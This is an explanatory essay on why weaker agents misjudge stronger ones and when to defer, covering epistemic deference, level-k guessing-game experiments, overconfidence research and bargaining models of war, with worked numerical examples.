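# Underestimating a stronger agent: conflict, and when to defer

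## What it means to be weaker, to misjudge and to defer

Underestimating a stronger agent means judging it less able than it is, and so resisting it, competing with it or overruling it when giving way would have been better. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by choosing among actions, such as a person, a company, an army or a computer program. A patient who rejects a sound diagnosis may be making this mistake, and so may a government that starts a war it has little chance of winning. People also make the opposite mistake and give way to someone who is wrong, so always yielding to whoever seems stronger does not solve the problem. Philosophers have mostly treated the problem as one of disagreement between thinkers. Economists and political scientists encounter it in bargaining and war, and computer scientists do when they design machines that must sometimes leave a decision to a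 person.

### Limits and competence

All of these agents are bounded, meaning that limits on their knowledge, their model of the world or their computing power prevent them from working out the best action in every case. The economist Herbert Simon made this the starting point of his theory of bounded rationality. An agent that cannot compute the best plan over all possible futures settles for one that looks adequate, given what it understands and its available resources. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's idea to present-day AI agents, which must keep deciding how much computation, money and human attention to use, and how much risk to take, in making each decision. Passing a question up to a supervisor, for example, uses human attention.

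Boundedness can also be measured. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses two numbers. A failure rate, between 0 and 1, limits how far the agent's chance of reaching a goal may fall below an optimal agent's. A maximum depth limits how complex a goal can be before that guarantee no longer applies. The same agent can therefore be close to optimal on simple goals and have no guarantee on more complex ones.

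Being weaker can mean knowing less or reasoning worse. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, traces our imperfect beliefs to both, since our evidence is incomplete and we do not always respond to it in the best way. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the example of a weather forecaster to illustrate why the two call for different treatment. If she has plenty of data but is plainly drunk, she lacks judgement and you should discount her forecast. If she is sober but does not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should adopt the chance of rain she would give if she knew, rather than the 5% she actually gives.

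Competence here means how reliably an agent judges correctly, or achieves its aims, in a given domain. To compare two agents' competence, we have to specify the domain and the conditions. Elga points out that you may count a friend as your equal in arithmetic but not in disputes about euthanasia, and that her reliability may drop on a hot day if heat muddles her.

### What "stronger than you" can mean

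Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, sets a demanding standard. It defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if you can neither predict its errors nor think of a better plan for its goals.

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors, though it may well be wrong. A superintelligent machine may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you would have no reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led you to expect this would also be available to the machine, which would already have corrected for it. Prices of heavily traded shares are the closest familiar example. Crashes show that the market can be badly wrong, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% move a month ahead.

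An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. If you expect such an agent to do X and then notice that Y would serve its goals better, you should no longer predict X. If the agent does X anyway, you most likely missed a flaw in Y or an advantage of X.

Few agents meet this standard broadly. An ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as efficient at chess, because the program will make no mistake that the player could recognise. Companies fall well short. A firm's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whose failings traders had known about for years, which means outsiders could see a better plan that the firm was not following. A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that "smarter in every way" is rarely the case that matters, since most arguments about powerful AI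 concern systems that are smarter than people in only some ways. The objection applies to deference too, because an agent that is far from efficient can still deserve deference on a particular question if it is more likely to be right than whoever is deferring.

### Knowing the outcome without knowing the moves

A weaker agent cannot check a stronger one by predicting what it will do. The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that no one could write it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vinge, uses as its main example Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making them yourself. Its programmers could not do this, because they had built a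 program stronger than they were, but they still knew that it would try to win and would probably succeed. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of where they will lead.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that another agent is stronger. A weak player watching Kasparov face a lesser grandmaster would guess the same next move for either man, the best one he can find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of who will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but can confidently predict that they will arrive.

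Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), turns this into a way of recognising agents. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He need not share her goals. He cannot predict her moves, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as any plan he can think of. Demski calls this kind of agency Vingean. Bob also has little need to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

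Suppose Bob knows something that Alice does not, because he moved the cheese this morning. When she turns left, Bob can now infer what she believes, but he has to keep her map of the house separate from his own. Elga's cloud-seeder is in this position with the forecaster. At the far end of Demski's spectrum, Alice is so simple that Bob can predict everything she does, and she no longer has Vingean agency from his point of view. Most real pairs fall somewhere between the ends, where it is easy to misjudge the other agent. Bob has good reason to overrule Alice about the cheese, since he knows he moved it, but that is a poor reason to rate her low on everything else.

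### Deferring in belief, in action and in control

To defer is to adopt another agent's judgement, or to let its decision stand, in place of one's own. Demski's later essay *Meaning and Agency* gives the version for belief a simple form. Write P₁ for Alice's probabilities and P₂ for Bob's. Alice defers to Bob about a claim X if

P₁(X | P₂(X) = p) = p,

that is, if on learning that Bob gives X the probability p, she would give it p as well. Suppose Bob has looked at a tossed coin and Alice has not. She should take over his opinion of how it landed, and for that she need not think him infallible, only better placed than she is.

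Deferring in action means doing what the other agent would choose. It needs its own definition because knowing what an agent believes does not always reveal what it would choose. In Demski's example, there are three doors, numbered 1 to 3, and an adviser whose average estimate of the right door is 2. The adviser may be sure of door 2 or may have no idea which door is right, so we can copy the adviser's choice only if the adviser names a door. People also follow choices without sharing the beliefs behind them, as when a junior doctor carries out a treatment she privately doubts.

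When you defer in control, you go further and let the other agent decide without intervening. If you hand the decision over before knowing what the other agent will choose, you are delegating. For AI agents built on language models, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes delegating from asking for clarification, where the agent collects information and keeps the decision. Handing over a decision is most valuable before the agent has committed to a course of action, and can become less valuable as the side effects of its earlier actions accumulate.

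### A worked example

Suppose agents A and B answer yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. A is right 70% of the time and B 90%, and their errors are independent. A then learns that B has given the opposite answer. Under Elga's rule, A's confidence in its own answer should equal the chance it would have assigned, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. The table gives that chance first using B's true competence, and then for the case where A believes B is right only 60% of the time.

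| | B right 90% of the time (true) | B right 60% of the time (A's belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Only A right | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Only B right | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Both wrong | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| They disagree | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| A's chance of being right, given disagreement | 0.07/0.34, about 21% | 0.28/0.46, about 61% |

With the true figure, A should switch to B's answer, but with the false one A keeps its own, which is the right choice given what it believes. Over 100 questions the two will disagree about 34 times, and an A that always resists will be right in about 7 of those disputes and wrong in about 27. Overall it will be right 70% of the time, when deferring would have made it right 90% of the time. The two columns differ only in the figure A uses, since the question, the answers, A's own skill and both agents' goals are the same.

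Misjudging B's competence reverses A's decision only if A's estimate of B falls below A's own 70%. If A thought B was right 75% of the time, it would underrate B but still yield, because it would give its own answer only a 44% chance of being right. *are two better than one* credits Shapley and Grofman (1984) and Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with proving the general rule for group decisions, that the best voting rule gives a judge of competence p a weight proportional to ln(p/(1−p)). Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, extends the result from votes to other inputs, such as degrees of belief. On this scale A weighs 0.85 and B weighs 2.20, so B's answer should prevail. Two independent agents of A's quality who agree with each other weigh only 1.69 together, so it would take a third to outweigh B.

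Independence is a strong assumption, and *Jury theorems* lists it among the premises from which the Marquis de Condorcet derived the first results of this kind in 1785. In the two-agent example, though, A's chance of being right in a disagreement never exceeds 25%, however the two agents' errors are linked. B is wrong 10% of the time, so A can be the only one right in at most 10% of cases. At that maximum, B is the only one right in 30% of cases.

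The example also shows the difference between two attitudes to an expert that *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) takes from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. You can treat the expert's word as evidence to combine with your own, or as an authority that replaces your own reasoning. A acts on B's answer either way, but with different confidence. If A lets B's answer replace its own, it will be 90% confident in every answer B gives. If A combines the two, it will be about 95% confident when they agree and 79% when they disagree.

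### Four mistakes behind one refusal

An onlooker who sees A reject B's correct answer cannot tell why. A may have underrated B, but at least three other causes produce the same behaviour, and even the same 61%.

A may overrate itself. If it knows that B is right 90% of the time but estimates its own accuracy at about 93%, it will again give itself a 61% chance of being right when they disagree.

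A may also misread B's goals. The airport passenger must believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city. If he doubts the friend's intentions, he may seize the wheel from an excellent driver. In the numerical example, suppose A accepts that B knows the answer 90% of the time but suspects that B deliberately states the opposite in three cases out of eight. To A, B's answers are then only as reliable as those of an honest agent who is right 60% of the time. Doubts about goals are often reasonable, and B's superior knowledge gives A no reason to defer if B will use it for other ends. When an agent and an expert want the same things, the agent will gladly delegate exactly when it expects the expert to be more accurate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows how this stops being true when their values differ.

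Finally, A may mistake a good move for a blunder. Arbital describes a program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs. But a surprising move by Deep Blue should make you less confident of winning, because its search probably found something you missed, while the same move by RandomBlue should make you more confident. Someone who respects Deep Blue before the game can still mistake its strangest move for a slip. This mistake becomes more tempting as the gap in ability grows. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares the extreme case to someone from the 11th century who is shown an air conditioner's blueprint and might not recognise it as a solution even when told that it is one.

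Sometimes an answer that looks strange is a blunder. Elga discusses a case of Christensen's in which two friends split the bill for a modest dinner. One calculates that each owes $28, and the other calculates $280. The first is entitled to trust her own figure, because answers that look absurd to her in simple arithmetic are usually wrong. If the two had often found each other's answers absurd, and each had had to concede about half the time, she could not have taken the absurdity as evidence of a mistake. Her entitlement depends on how reliably answers that seemed absurd to her have turned out to be wrong, and a much weaker agent may have no such record in the domain where it most needs one.

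The four mistakes need different remedies. B's track record corrects A's underestimate of B, and A's own track record corrects its overestimate of itself. Neither record will reassure A if it distrusts B's intentions. If A has misread a single brilliant move by B, it may have to wait and see how the move turns out.

### Common priors and equilibrium

Much of the formal work on these mistakes assumes a common prior and an equilibrium, which together leave little room for them. Under a common prior, all agents begin with the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have since received. If A and B had seen the same record of B's answers, they would rate B alike. A might still rate B too low after seeing an unlucky sample, but it would have no general tendency to do so. In an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, and each agent has correct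 expectations about how the others play. A player may not know how strong its opponent is in a particular contest, but it does not misjudge how strong and weak opponents behave. A model in which A keeps rating B at 60% while B keeps scoring 90% must therefore drop at least one of these assumptions or explain why B's record never reaches A.

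## Models of how a weaker agent comes to underestimate a stronger one

A may not learn B's record because nobody tells A which answers were right. A patient who rejects a diagnosis may never find out whether it was correct, and voters who reject an expert's policy do not see how it would have worked. A can still compare B's answers with its own, but that comparison alone can badly mislead A. In other models, A has full information about results but is limited in how far it can reason or what kinds of opponent it can imagine.

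### Judging another agent by one's own answers

In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions and independent errors, let A be right with probability p and B with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9, they agree on 66% of questions. If A knows this rate and its own accuracy, it can solve for B's:

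q = (a − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

If A knows it is right 70% of the time, it correctly estimates B's accuracy as 0.36/0.40, or 90%, without being shown any of the right answers.

Now suppose A believes that it is right 95% of the time. From the same rate of agreement, A calculates that B is right about 68% of the time (0.61/0.90). A's count and algebra are correct, but it has blamed B for most of its own errors. The next time they disagree, A will think its own answer has a 90% chance of being right, when the true chance is 21%.

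A much smaller conceit is enough to reverse A's decision. The formula for agreement can also be written as

(2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 2a − 1,

where 2p − 1 is A's edge over guessing, which runs from 0 for a coin-tosser to 1 for someone who is always right. The two edges must multiply to 0.32, so if A doubles its own edge in its imagination, it halves B's. A will rank itself above B once it puts its own accuracy higher than about 78%, only eight points too high. The formula also gives the same result if A and B swap accuracies, so comparing answers cannot tell A which of them is the better judge.

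Asking more questions does not correct A's estimate of B's accuracy. After 100 questions the estimate is 68%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. After 10,000 the estimate is the same but the standard error is half a point, so A is more confident in a wrong estimate. More disagreement lowers the estimate further. If the questions become harder for A alone and its accuracy drops to 60%, the two agree only 58% of the time. If A still believes its own accuracy is 95%, it then estimates B's at 59%.

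Feedback on outcomes quickly corrects A's error. A expects to win nine disputes in ten but wins about one in five. It would put the chance of losing the first three disputes at one in 1,000, but this happens half the time. A could also correct its estimate of B without seeing B's results. A test that A takes alone would show that its own accuracy is 70%, and A could then work out B's accuracy from how often they agree.

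These results depend on the agents' errors being independent. Two agents that learned from the same faulty textbook will agree more often than the formula predicts, which raises A's estimate of B. The number of possible answers matters less. When there are many, two wrong agents rarely give the same answer, so agreement falls towards pq, and an A that believes it is 95% accurate would estimate B's accuracy at 66%.

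### Assuming that others think less

Rivals in a game or a market also have to judge how far ahead the others are thinking. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses without considering the other players. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks the best reply to that, a level-2 player picks the best reply to level 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 therefore believes it is one step ahead of everyone else.

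Economists often study this with a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so guessing above 67 makes no sense. If everyone realises this, guessing above 44 makes no sense either, and repeating the argument leads to 0, the only equilibrium. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50. Players at each higher level assume everyone else is one level below them, so a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15.

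Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) in each round. The average first guess was about 37, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth showed three or more steps of reasoning. A guess of 33 is the best reply to an average of 50, so a player who chose it had underrated the others. But the winning number was about 25, so players who reasoned two steps did well, and anyone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. In this game, assuming that the others reasoned perfectly was a worse mistake than slightly underestimating them.

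Each group played four rounds, and Nagel wrote all the numbers on the blackboard after each one. The median guess fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. For each later round, Nagel measured depth by counting steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Two steps remained the most common depth throughout, and the share of players at that depth rose from 31% in the second round to 48% in the fourth. Feedback brought the guesses down without making most players reason further. Nagel found that a simpler rule described their learning better, in which players adjusted downwards in the next round if they had guessed too high and upwards if they had guessed too low.

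In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Camerer, Ho and Chong changed what players are assumed to believe about each other. A player who thinks k steps knows the relative numbers of players who think 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1 steps, but believes that nobody else thinks as many steps as it does. The economists justified this last assumption by arguing that people have mental limits, such as limited working memory, which they do not always understand, and that they tend to be overconfident about their skill relative to others.

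The proportion of players who think k steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A k-step player assumes that the other players follow the part of this distribution below k, scaled up to sum to one. In 24 sets of guessing-game data, the median estimate of τ was 1.61, and Camerer and colleagues suggest using 1.5 to predict play in new games. The table shows guesses in the two-thirds game under both models, using τ = 1.5. The last column gives the share of all players who think k or more steps, whom the k-step player overlooks.

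| Steps of thinking | Guess, plain level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy | Share of players overlooked, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 78% |
| 2 | 22 | 27 | 44% |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | 19% |
| 4 | 10 | 23 | 7% |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the weakest thinkers underrate the others most, and the error fades as players think more steps. In the plain level-k model, a four-step player believes that everyone else thinks three steps. This overrates most of them, so the player's guess of 10 would be far too low.

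Both models assume that players underestimate each other, so a good fit to the data is only indirect evidence that they do. Camerer and colleagues also tested a version in which players recognise that some others reason as well as they do, and it fitted five data sets less well. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports a more direct test. It treats the cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a broader model in which players underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. Experiments designed to distinguish this model from its competitors found evidence of such beliefs in some games but not all.

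### How stakes and opponents change the depth

A player may guess 33 because he cannot see the next step, or because he sees it and doubts that the others do. Alaoui and Penta (2016) separate these explanations in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. In their model, a player keeps reasoning as long as one more step is worth the mental effort. The value of the step depends on the payoffs, and the effort depends on his ability. He weighs only the next step because he cannot know what he will find in steps he has not yet thought through. The last step he takes is his cognitive bound, k̂.

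How he plays also depends on his opponent. From her ability and her stakes, as he sees them, he estimates that she will think K steps. But he cannot attribute to her a step that he has not worked out himself, so he allows for only

min(k̂ − 1, K)

steps, and plays one level above that. Suppose his own bound is 4. Against an opponent he puts at 1, he plays at level 2. Against one he puts at 6, he can allow for only 3 steps, and plays at level 4. He may be quite sure that she is the stronger player and still prepare for a weaker one, because he cannot work out what her extra steps would lead her to do.

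The model predicts that players reason further when the stakes rise for everyone. If the stakes rise only for his opponent, a player changes his play only if he thinks she is the weaker of the two, because against a stronger opponent he is already playing at his limit. His best move also depends on whether he thinks she underrates him. Suppose he has a bound of 5 and she has a bound of 3. If he thinks she respects his ability, he expects her to play at level 3 and plays at level 4. If he thinks she credits him with only one step, he expects her to play at level 2 and plays at level 3.

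Alaoui and Penta (2014), in the working paper that preceded the article, tested these predictions on 120 students in Barcelona. Two players each chose a whole number from 11 to 20 and received that many tokens. A player who chose one less than the other received 20 more, and if both chose the same number, each received 10 more. The obvious choice is 20, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, so a lower number indicates more steps of reasoning. Some students knew whether their opponent studied sciences or humanities, and others knew whether their opponent had scored high or low on a test. In some rounds, a student played against a number that someone in the other group had chosen against a member of their own group. These rounds showed whether students considered what their opponents believed.

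The students chose as if they had reasoned further when the bonus was larger or when they had reason to think their opponents were more sophisticated. Their beliefs about their opponents mattered more when the bonus was small. A player's choice in a single game is a poor measure of ability because it also reflects the stakes and the opponent. In a later experiment with the same kind of game, reported in Acikgoz's *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game differs between financial professionals and students*, the professionals chose lower numbers than the students, although the two groups scored about the same on a test of cognitive reflection.

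### When the stronger agent does not fit in the model

A player who reasons too few steps still has the right game in mind, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers agents whose whole picture of the world leaves out the truth. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Because Emmy is smaller than that world, she can't hold a complete description of it in her mind.

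An agent that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a set of hypotheses and becomes more confident in those that fit its observations. Most guarantees that it will learn the truth assume realizability, meaning that the agent gives the true hypothesis some probability from the start. Emmy cannot rely on realizability, which is even harder to achieve when the environment contains other agents. If A predicts B by simulating B's reasoning, and B predicts A in the same way, neither simulation ever finishes. Theorists have solved this problem only for agents with unlimited computing power.

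Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of each hypothesis as an expert and of its probability as the agent's trust in that expert. An agent that starts with trust π and follows Bayes' rule is still guaranteed a total logarithmic loss no more than log(1/π) above the expert's. If π is 1%, this limit equals the penalty for giving a 1% chance to one event that then happens. The expert can be a hypothesis as simple as "B is right 90% of the time", so a weak agent can learn to trust a strong one without being able to simulate it.

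The guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, an agent's estimates of quantities it cannot observe may be badly wrong, and its opinions may swing back and forth forever. Competence is one of these quantities. The A that was certain of its own 95% gave no probability to the true values, 70% for itself and 90% for B, but it could still predict exactly how often the two would agree.

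An agent that sees every outcome may still underestimate a better adviser if it considers too few hypotheses about the adviser's accuracy. Suppose A knows that its own accuracy is 70%, but believes that advisers are either poor and right 60% of the time, or excellent and right 90% of the time. Each correct answer from B multiplies the odds that B is excellent by 1.5, and each wrong answer divides them by 4. If B is right 75% of the time, it gives three correct answers for every wrong one. The three correct answers multiply the odds by about 3.4, which is less than the factor of 4 lost to the wrong one, so the odds fall over time. A grows certain that B is poor and never defers to it, although B is more accurate than A. If B were right about 77% of the time, A's opinion would never settle. At 80%, A would grow certain that B was excellent, and would overrate it.

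Missing hypotheses can therefore lead to either mistake. They lead an agent to underrate its opponent when every opponent it can imagine is weaker than the real one, as when Alaoui and Penta's player cannot conceive of his opponent's extra steps. The error can also persist. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that wrongly expect an action to turn out badly, so they avoid it and may never get the feedback that would show them their mistake. An agent that never defers may be in the same position, especially if it sees only the results of its own choices.

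### Underrating others without bias

People can also underrate others without conceit, shallow reasoning or a missing hypothesis. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separate three things that psychologists had all called overconfidence: overestimating your own performance, ranking yourself too high relative to others, and being too sure of your beliefs. The first two tend to occur on different tasks. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but believe they are worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their own performance but believe they are better than others.

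Moore and Healy explain this by what people know. After a task, you have imperfect information about how you did and even less about how anyone else did. Suppose a student is about to take a ten-question quiz and expects everyone to score about 5. Her score will depend on how easy the quiz is, which affects everyone, and on her own skill and luck. Afterwards she has a gut feeling about her score, which is right on average but subject to error. Write v_S for her uncertainty about how easy the quiz is, v_L for the variance due to individual skill and luck, and v_E for the variance of the error in her gut feeling. Bayes' rule tells her to move her estimates from 5 towards her gut feeling, by the fraction

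(v_S + v_L) / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

for her own score, and by the smaller fraction

v_S / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

for anyone else's. The second fraction is smaller because she may have done well through her own skill or luck, which would not have helped the others.

If the three variances are equal, the fractions are two-thirds and one-third. Suppose the quiz is easy, everyone scores 8, and her gut feeling is accurate. She estimates her own score at 7 and everyone else's at 6, so she ranks herself above people who did just as well. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2, she estimates her own score at 3 and everyone else's at 4, so she ranks herself too low. Her reasoning is faultless both times, and a class of students like her could have a common prior. Over many quizzes their errors would cancel out, but on any one easy quiz they would all tend to rank themselves too high.

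Since she knows nothing specific about B, she bases her estimate of B's score only on how the quiz went for her. If B scores 10 on the easy quiz, she still estimates B's score at 6. On this account, a weaker agent will resist a stronger one on tasks that the weaker agent found easier than expected, and will defer to it too much on hard tasks. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

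Feedback also works differently here than when A compares answers with B. If the student learns that she scored 8, she raises her estimate of the others only to 6.5, so the gap she sees between herself and them widens from 1 point to 1.5. She has to see the others' scores to correct it.

The two accounts conflict on hard questions, where people tend to overestimate their own accuracy. If A knows nothing about B's answers, Moore and Healy's model predicts that A will rank B above itself and defer. If A can compare answers and is certain of its inflated view of itself, it will blame the disagreements on B and resist. If A is less certain, it could take the same disagreements as a sign that it is doing badly. A's response therefore depends largely on how sure it is of its view of itself, and Moore and Healy find that being too sure is the most persistent of the three kinds of overconfidence.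 When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer to a factual question, the range contains it less than half the time.

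## Games in which misjudged strength leads to conflict

An agent that underrates a stronger rival will not necessarily fight it, because fighting is wasteful and two rivals who can bargain usually have some deal available that both would prefer. Political scientists have studied why such deals fail, mostly in the context of war. In their models, a low opinion of a rival can lead to a fight in several ways. Agents whose beliefs are entirely reasonable can also end up fighting, so a conflict alone is not evidence that either side misjudged the other.

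### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon posed the puzzle in 1995, and Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, restate it in a simple form. Two states, S and D, dispute something worth 1 to each of them, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. D wins with probability p and S with probability 1 − p, and fighting costs them c_D and c_S. War is therefore worth p − c_D to D and 1 − p − c_S to S, which add up to less than 1. Both sides prefer peace if D's share lies between

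p − c_D and p + c_S.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is always c_D + c_S, so however unequal the two sides are, there is a deal both prefer to war. Inequality only changes the terms of that deal. If D would win a war 70% of the time and c_D and c_S are both 0.1, D should accept any share above 0.6 and S should concede up to 0.8.

Misjudgement can close the range. Suppose S puts its own chance of winning at s and D puts its own at d. S will not take less than s − c_S and D will not take less than d − c_D, so no division satisfies them both if

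s + d > 1 + c_S + c_D.

The two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1. When their estimates add up to more, the result is mutual optimism, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey made famous as an explanation of war. A slight excess does not rule out a deal here. If D correctly expects to win 70% of the time, S can overrate its own chance by up to 20 percentage points before no acceptable deal remains. The more damage fighting would do to the two sides combined, the larger the error they can make and still have an acceptable deal available, so less damaging conflicts are easier to blunder into.

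### One offer to a rival of unknown strength

Blainey does not explain how optimism leads to fighting, but Slantchev and Tarar supply a mechanism. In their game, D is dissatisfied because its current share is smaller than what it could expect from a war. D may be strong, with probability p_h of winning, or weak, with a lower probability p_w. D knows which it is, but S knows only that D is strong with probability q. S makes a single offer, and war follows unless D accepts it.

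A strong D accepts any share of at least p_h − c_D, and a weak D any share of at least p_w − c_D. S should offer one of these two amounts, since anything in between gives a weak D more than it needs without satisfying a strong one. The table shows what S gets if a strong D wins 70% of the time and a weak D 30%, with costs of 0.1 each.

| Offer to D | If D is weak | If D is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Generous (0.6) | 0.4, in peace | 0.4, in peace |
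| Low (0.2) | 0.8, in peace | 0.2, on average, from war |

Compared with the generous offer, the low offer gains S 0.4 if D is weak and loses it 0.2 if D is strong. S should therefore take the risk unless a strong D is more than twice as likely as a weak one, which means unless q is above 2/3. In general, S should make the generous offer only if q is above the threshold

k = (p_h − p_w) / (p_h − p_w + c_D + c_S).

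Suppose the true chance of facing a strong D is 0.8, but S believes it is 0.5. S makes the low offer and expects to get 0.5 on average. It gets 0.32 on average, when the generous offer would have given it 0.4 for certain, and it fights 80% of the time instead of never. Averaged over both types of D, war wastes 0.16. S bears half of that loss, and the weak D bears the other half because it gets 0.2 instead of the 0.6 that a better-informed S would have offered. A strong D loses nothing, because war and the generous offer are both worth 0.6 to it.

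Underrating D hurts S only because S's belief falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If S believed the chance was 0.7, it would still underrate D but would make the generous offer, just as A in the earlier example could underrate B somewhat and still yield. S can also overrate D. If the true chance is 0.5 and S believes it is 0.8, S makes the generous offer and loses 0.1 on average, more than it lost by underrating D. This mistake doesn't lead to a fight, so a count of wars would miss it.

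The threshold is higher when war does less damage. If the damage to each side were only 0.02, S would have to be 91% sure that D was strong before making the generous offer. The threshold also rises with the gap between a strong and a weak D. If a strong D had a 90% chance of winning and a weak one 10%, with the original damage from war, the threshold would be 80%. It rises even though a strong D is now more dangerous, because satisfying a strong D takes 0.8 while a weak one would settle for nothing, so S can save much more by gambling that D is weak.

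### Wars without a mistake

S may also risk war when its beliefs are accurate. If S knows that D has a 0.6 chance of being strong, the low offer is worth 0.44 on average and the generous one 0.4, so S should make the low offer, even though it leads to war 60% of the time. Slantchev and Tarar call this the risk-return trade-off.

Such a war can break out even when the bargaining range is open. S puts its own chance of victory at 46%, and a strong D puts its own at 70%. These add up to 116%, below the 120% at which the range closes. Given their beliefs, both sides would rather accept any division that gives D between 0.60 and 0.64 than fight. S passes up these deals because it hopes for a better one.

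An onlooker therefore cannot tell from a single war whether S misjudged D, because once D refuses, S will wish it had offered 0.6 whether or not its beliefs were accurate. A long record of disputes would distinguish the two cases. An S with accurate beliefs meets strong rivals as often as it expects to, while the S that put the chance of a strong rival at 0.5 expects to fight half the time but fights 80% of the time.

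### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism should end once each side learns that the other also wants to fight. They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then announce at the same moment whether they want to play. If both want to play, the player with the higher number gains 1 and the other loses 1, a tie is worth 0, and each pays a small cost c, less than 1/6. If either declines, both get 0.

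Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Bob's number is lower half the time and higher a third of the time, so she expects to gain 1/6, which is more than the cost. She would also play with a 5 or a 6, but not with a 3 or less. Bob reasons the same way. But the game goes ahead only if Bob agrees, so Alice can infer something about his roll from his agreement. The table shows her expected gain, before the cost, if Bob plays only with certain numbers.

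| Alice's roll | Bob plays with any number | Bob plays with 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays with 5 or 6 | Bob plays only with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | +5/6 | +2/3 | +1/2 | 0 |

If Bob plays only with 4 or more, Alice's 4 can tie at best, so she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 for the same reason. Once neither plays with a 4, a 5 can also tie at best, so both should decline with a 5 too. (Even before that, the expected gain from playing a 5 was 0, which does not cover the cost.) That leaves only sixes, so if both play, they tie and each bears the cost for no gain. Neither player should therefore ever agree to play, even with a 6.

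Players who stop after the first step play whenever both have rolled 4 or more, which happens a quarter of the time. A player with a 4 loses two-thirds of these games and wins none. Her estimate of her chances was correct for a randomly chosen opponent, but she is facing one who has agreed to play.

Fey and Ramsay extend this reasoning to war, proving that war never occurs in equilibrium under certain assumptions. The two sides share a common prior and draw every possible inference from their private information. War happens only if both choose to stand firm, and both know when it is happening. Either side can always choose a settlement instead, and its terms can depend on the true balance of power but not on how the sides behaved in the crisis. War also wastes something that a settlement would save.

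The proof adds up what the two sides expect. Take all the situations in which they would fight. Averaged over these situations, each side's chance of winning must be at least as large as its share in the settlement plus its cost of fighting, or it would have settled. Adding the two sides together, the chances of winning come to 1 and the shares come to 1, so

1 ≥ 1 + the combined costs of fighting,

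which is impossible. If both sides seem willing to fight, then each should conclude that it has underrated its opponent or overrated itself, and at least one should settle.

### Which errors the theorem can absorb

Few leaders reason this well, so Fey and Ramsay also consider agents who miss some of the implications of what they hear. For example, a ruler's officials might report every sign of victory but keep quiet about signs of defeat. A perfect reasoner would take their silence as bad news, but this ruler infers nothing from it and still thinks he might win or lose. Fey and Ramsay prove that war still cannot occur in equilibrium if each side's errors satisfy two conditions. The agent must never rule out the true situation, and if any two sets of possibilities it might have in mind overlap, one must contain the other.

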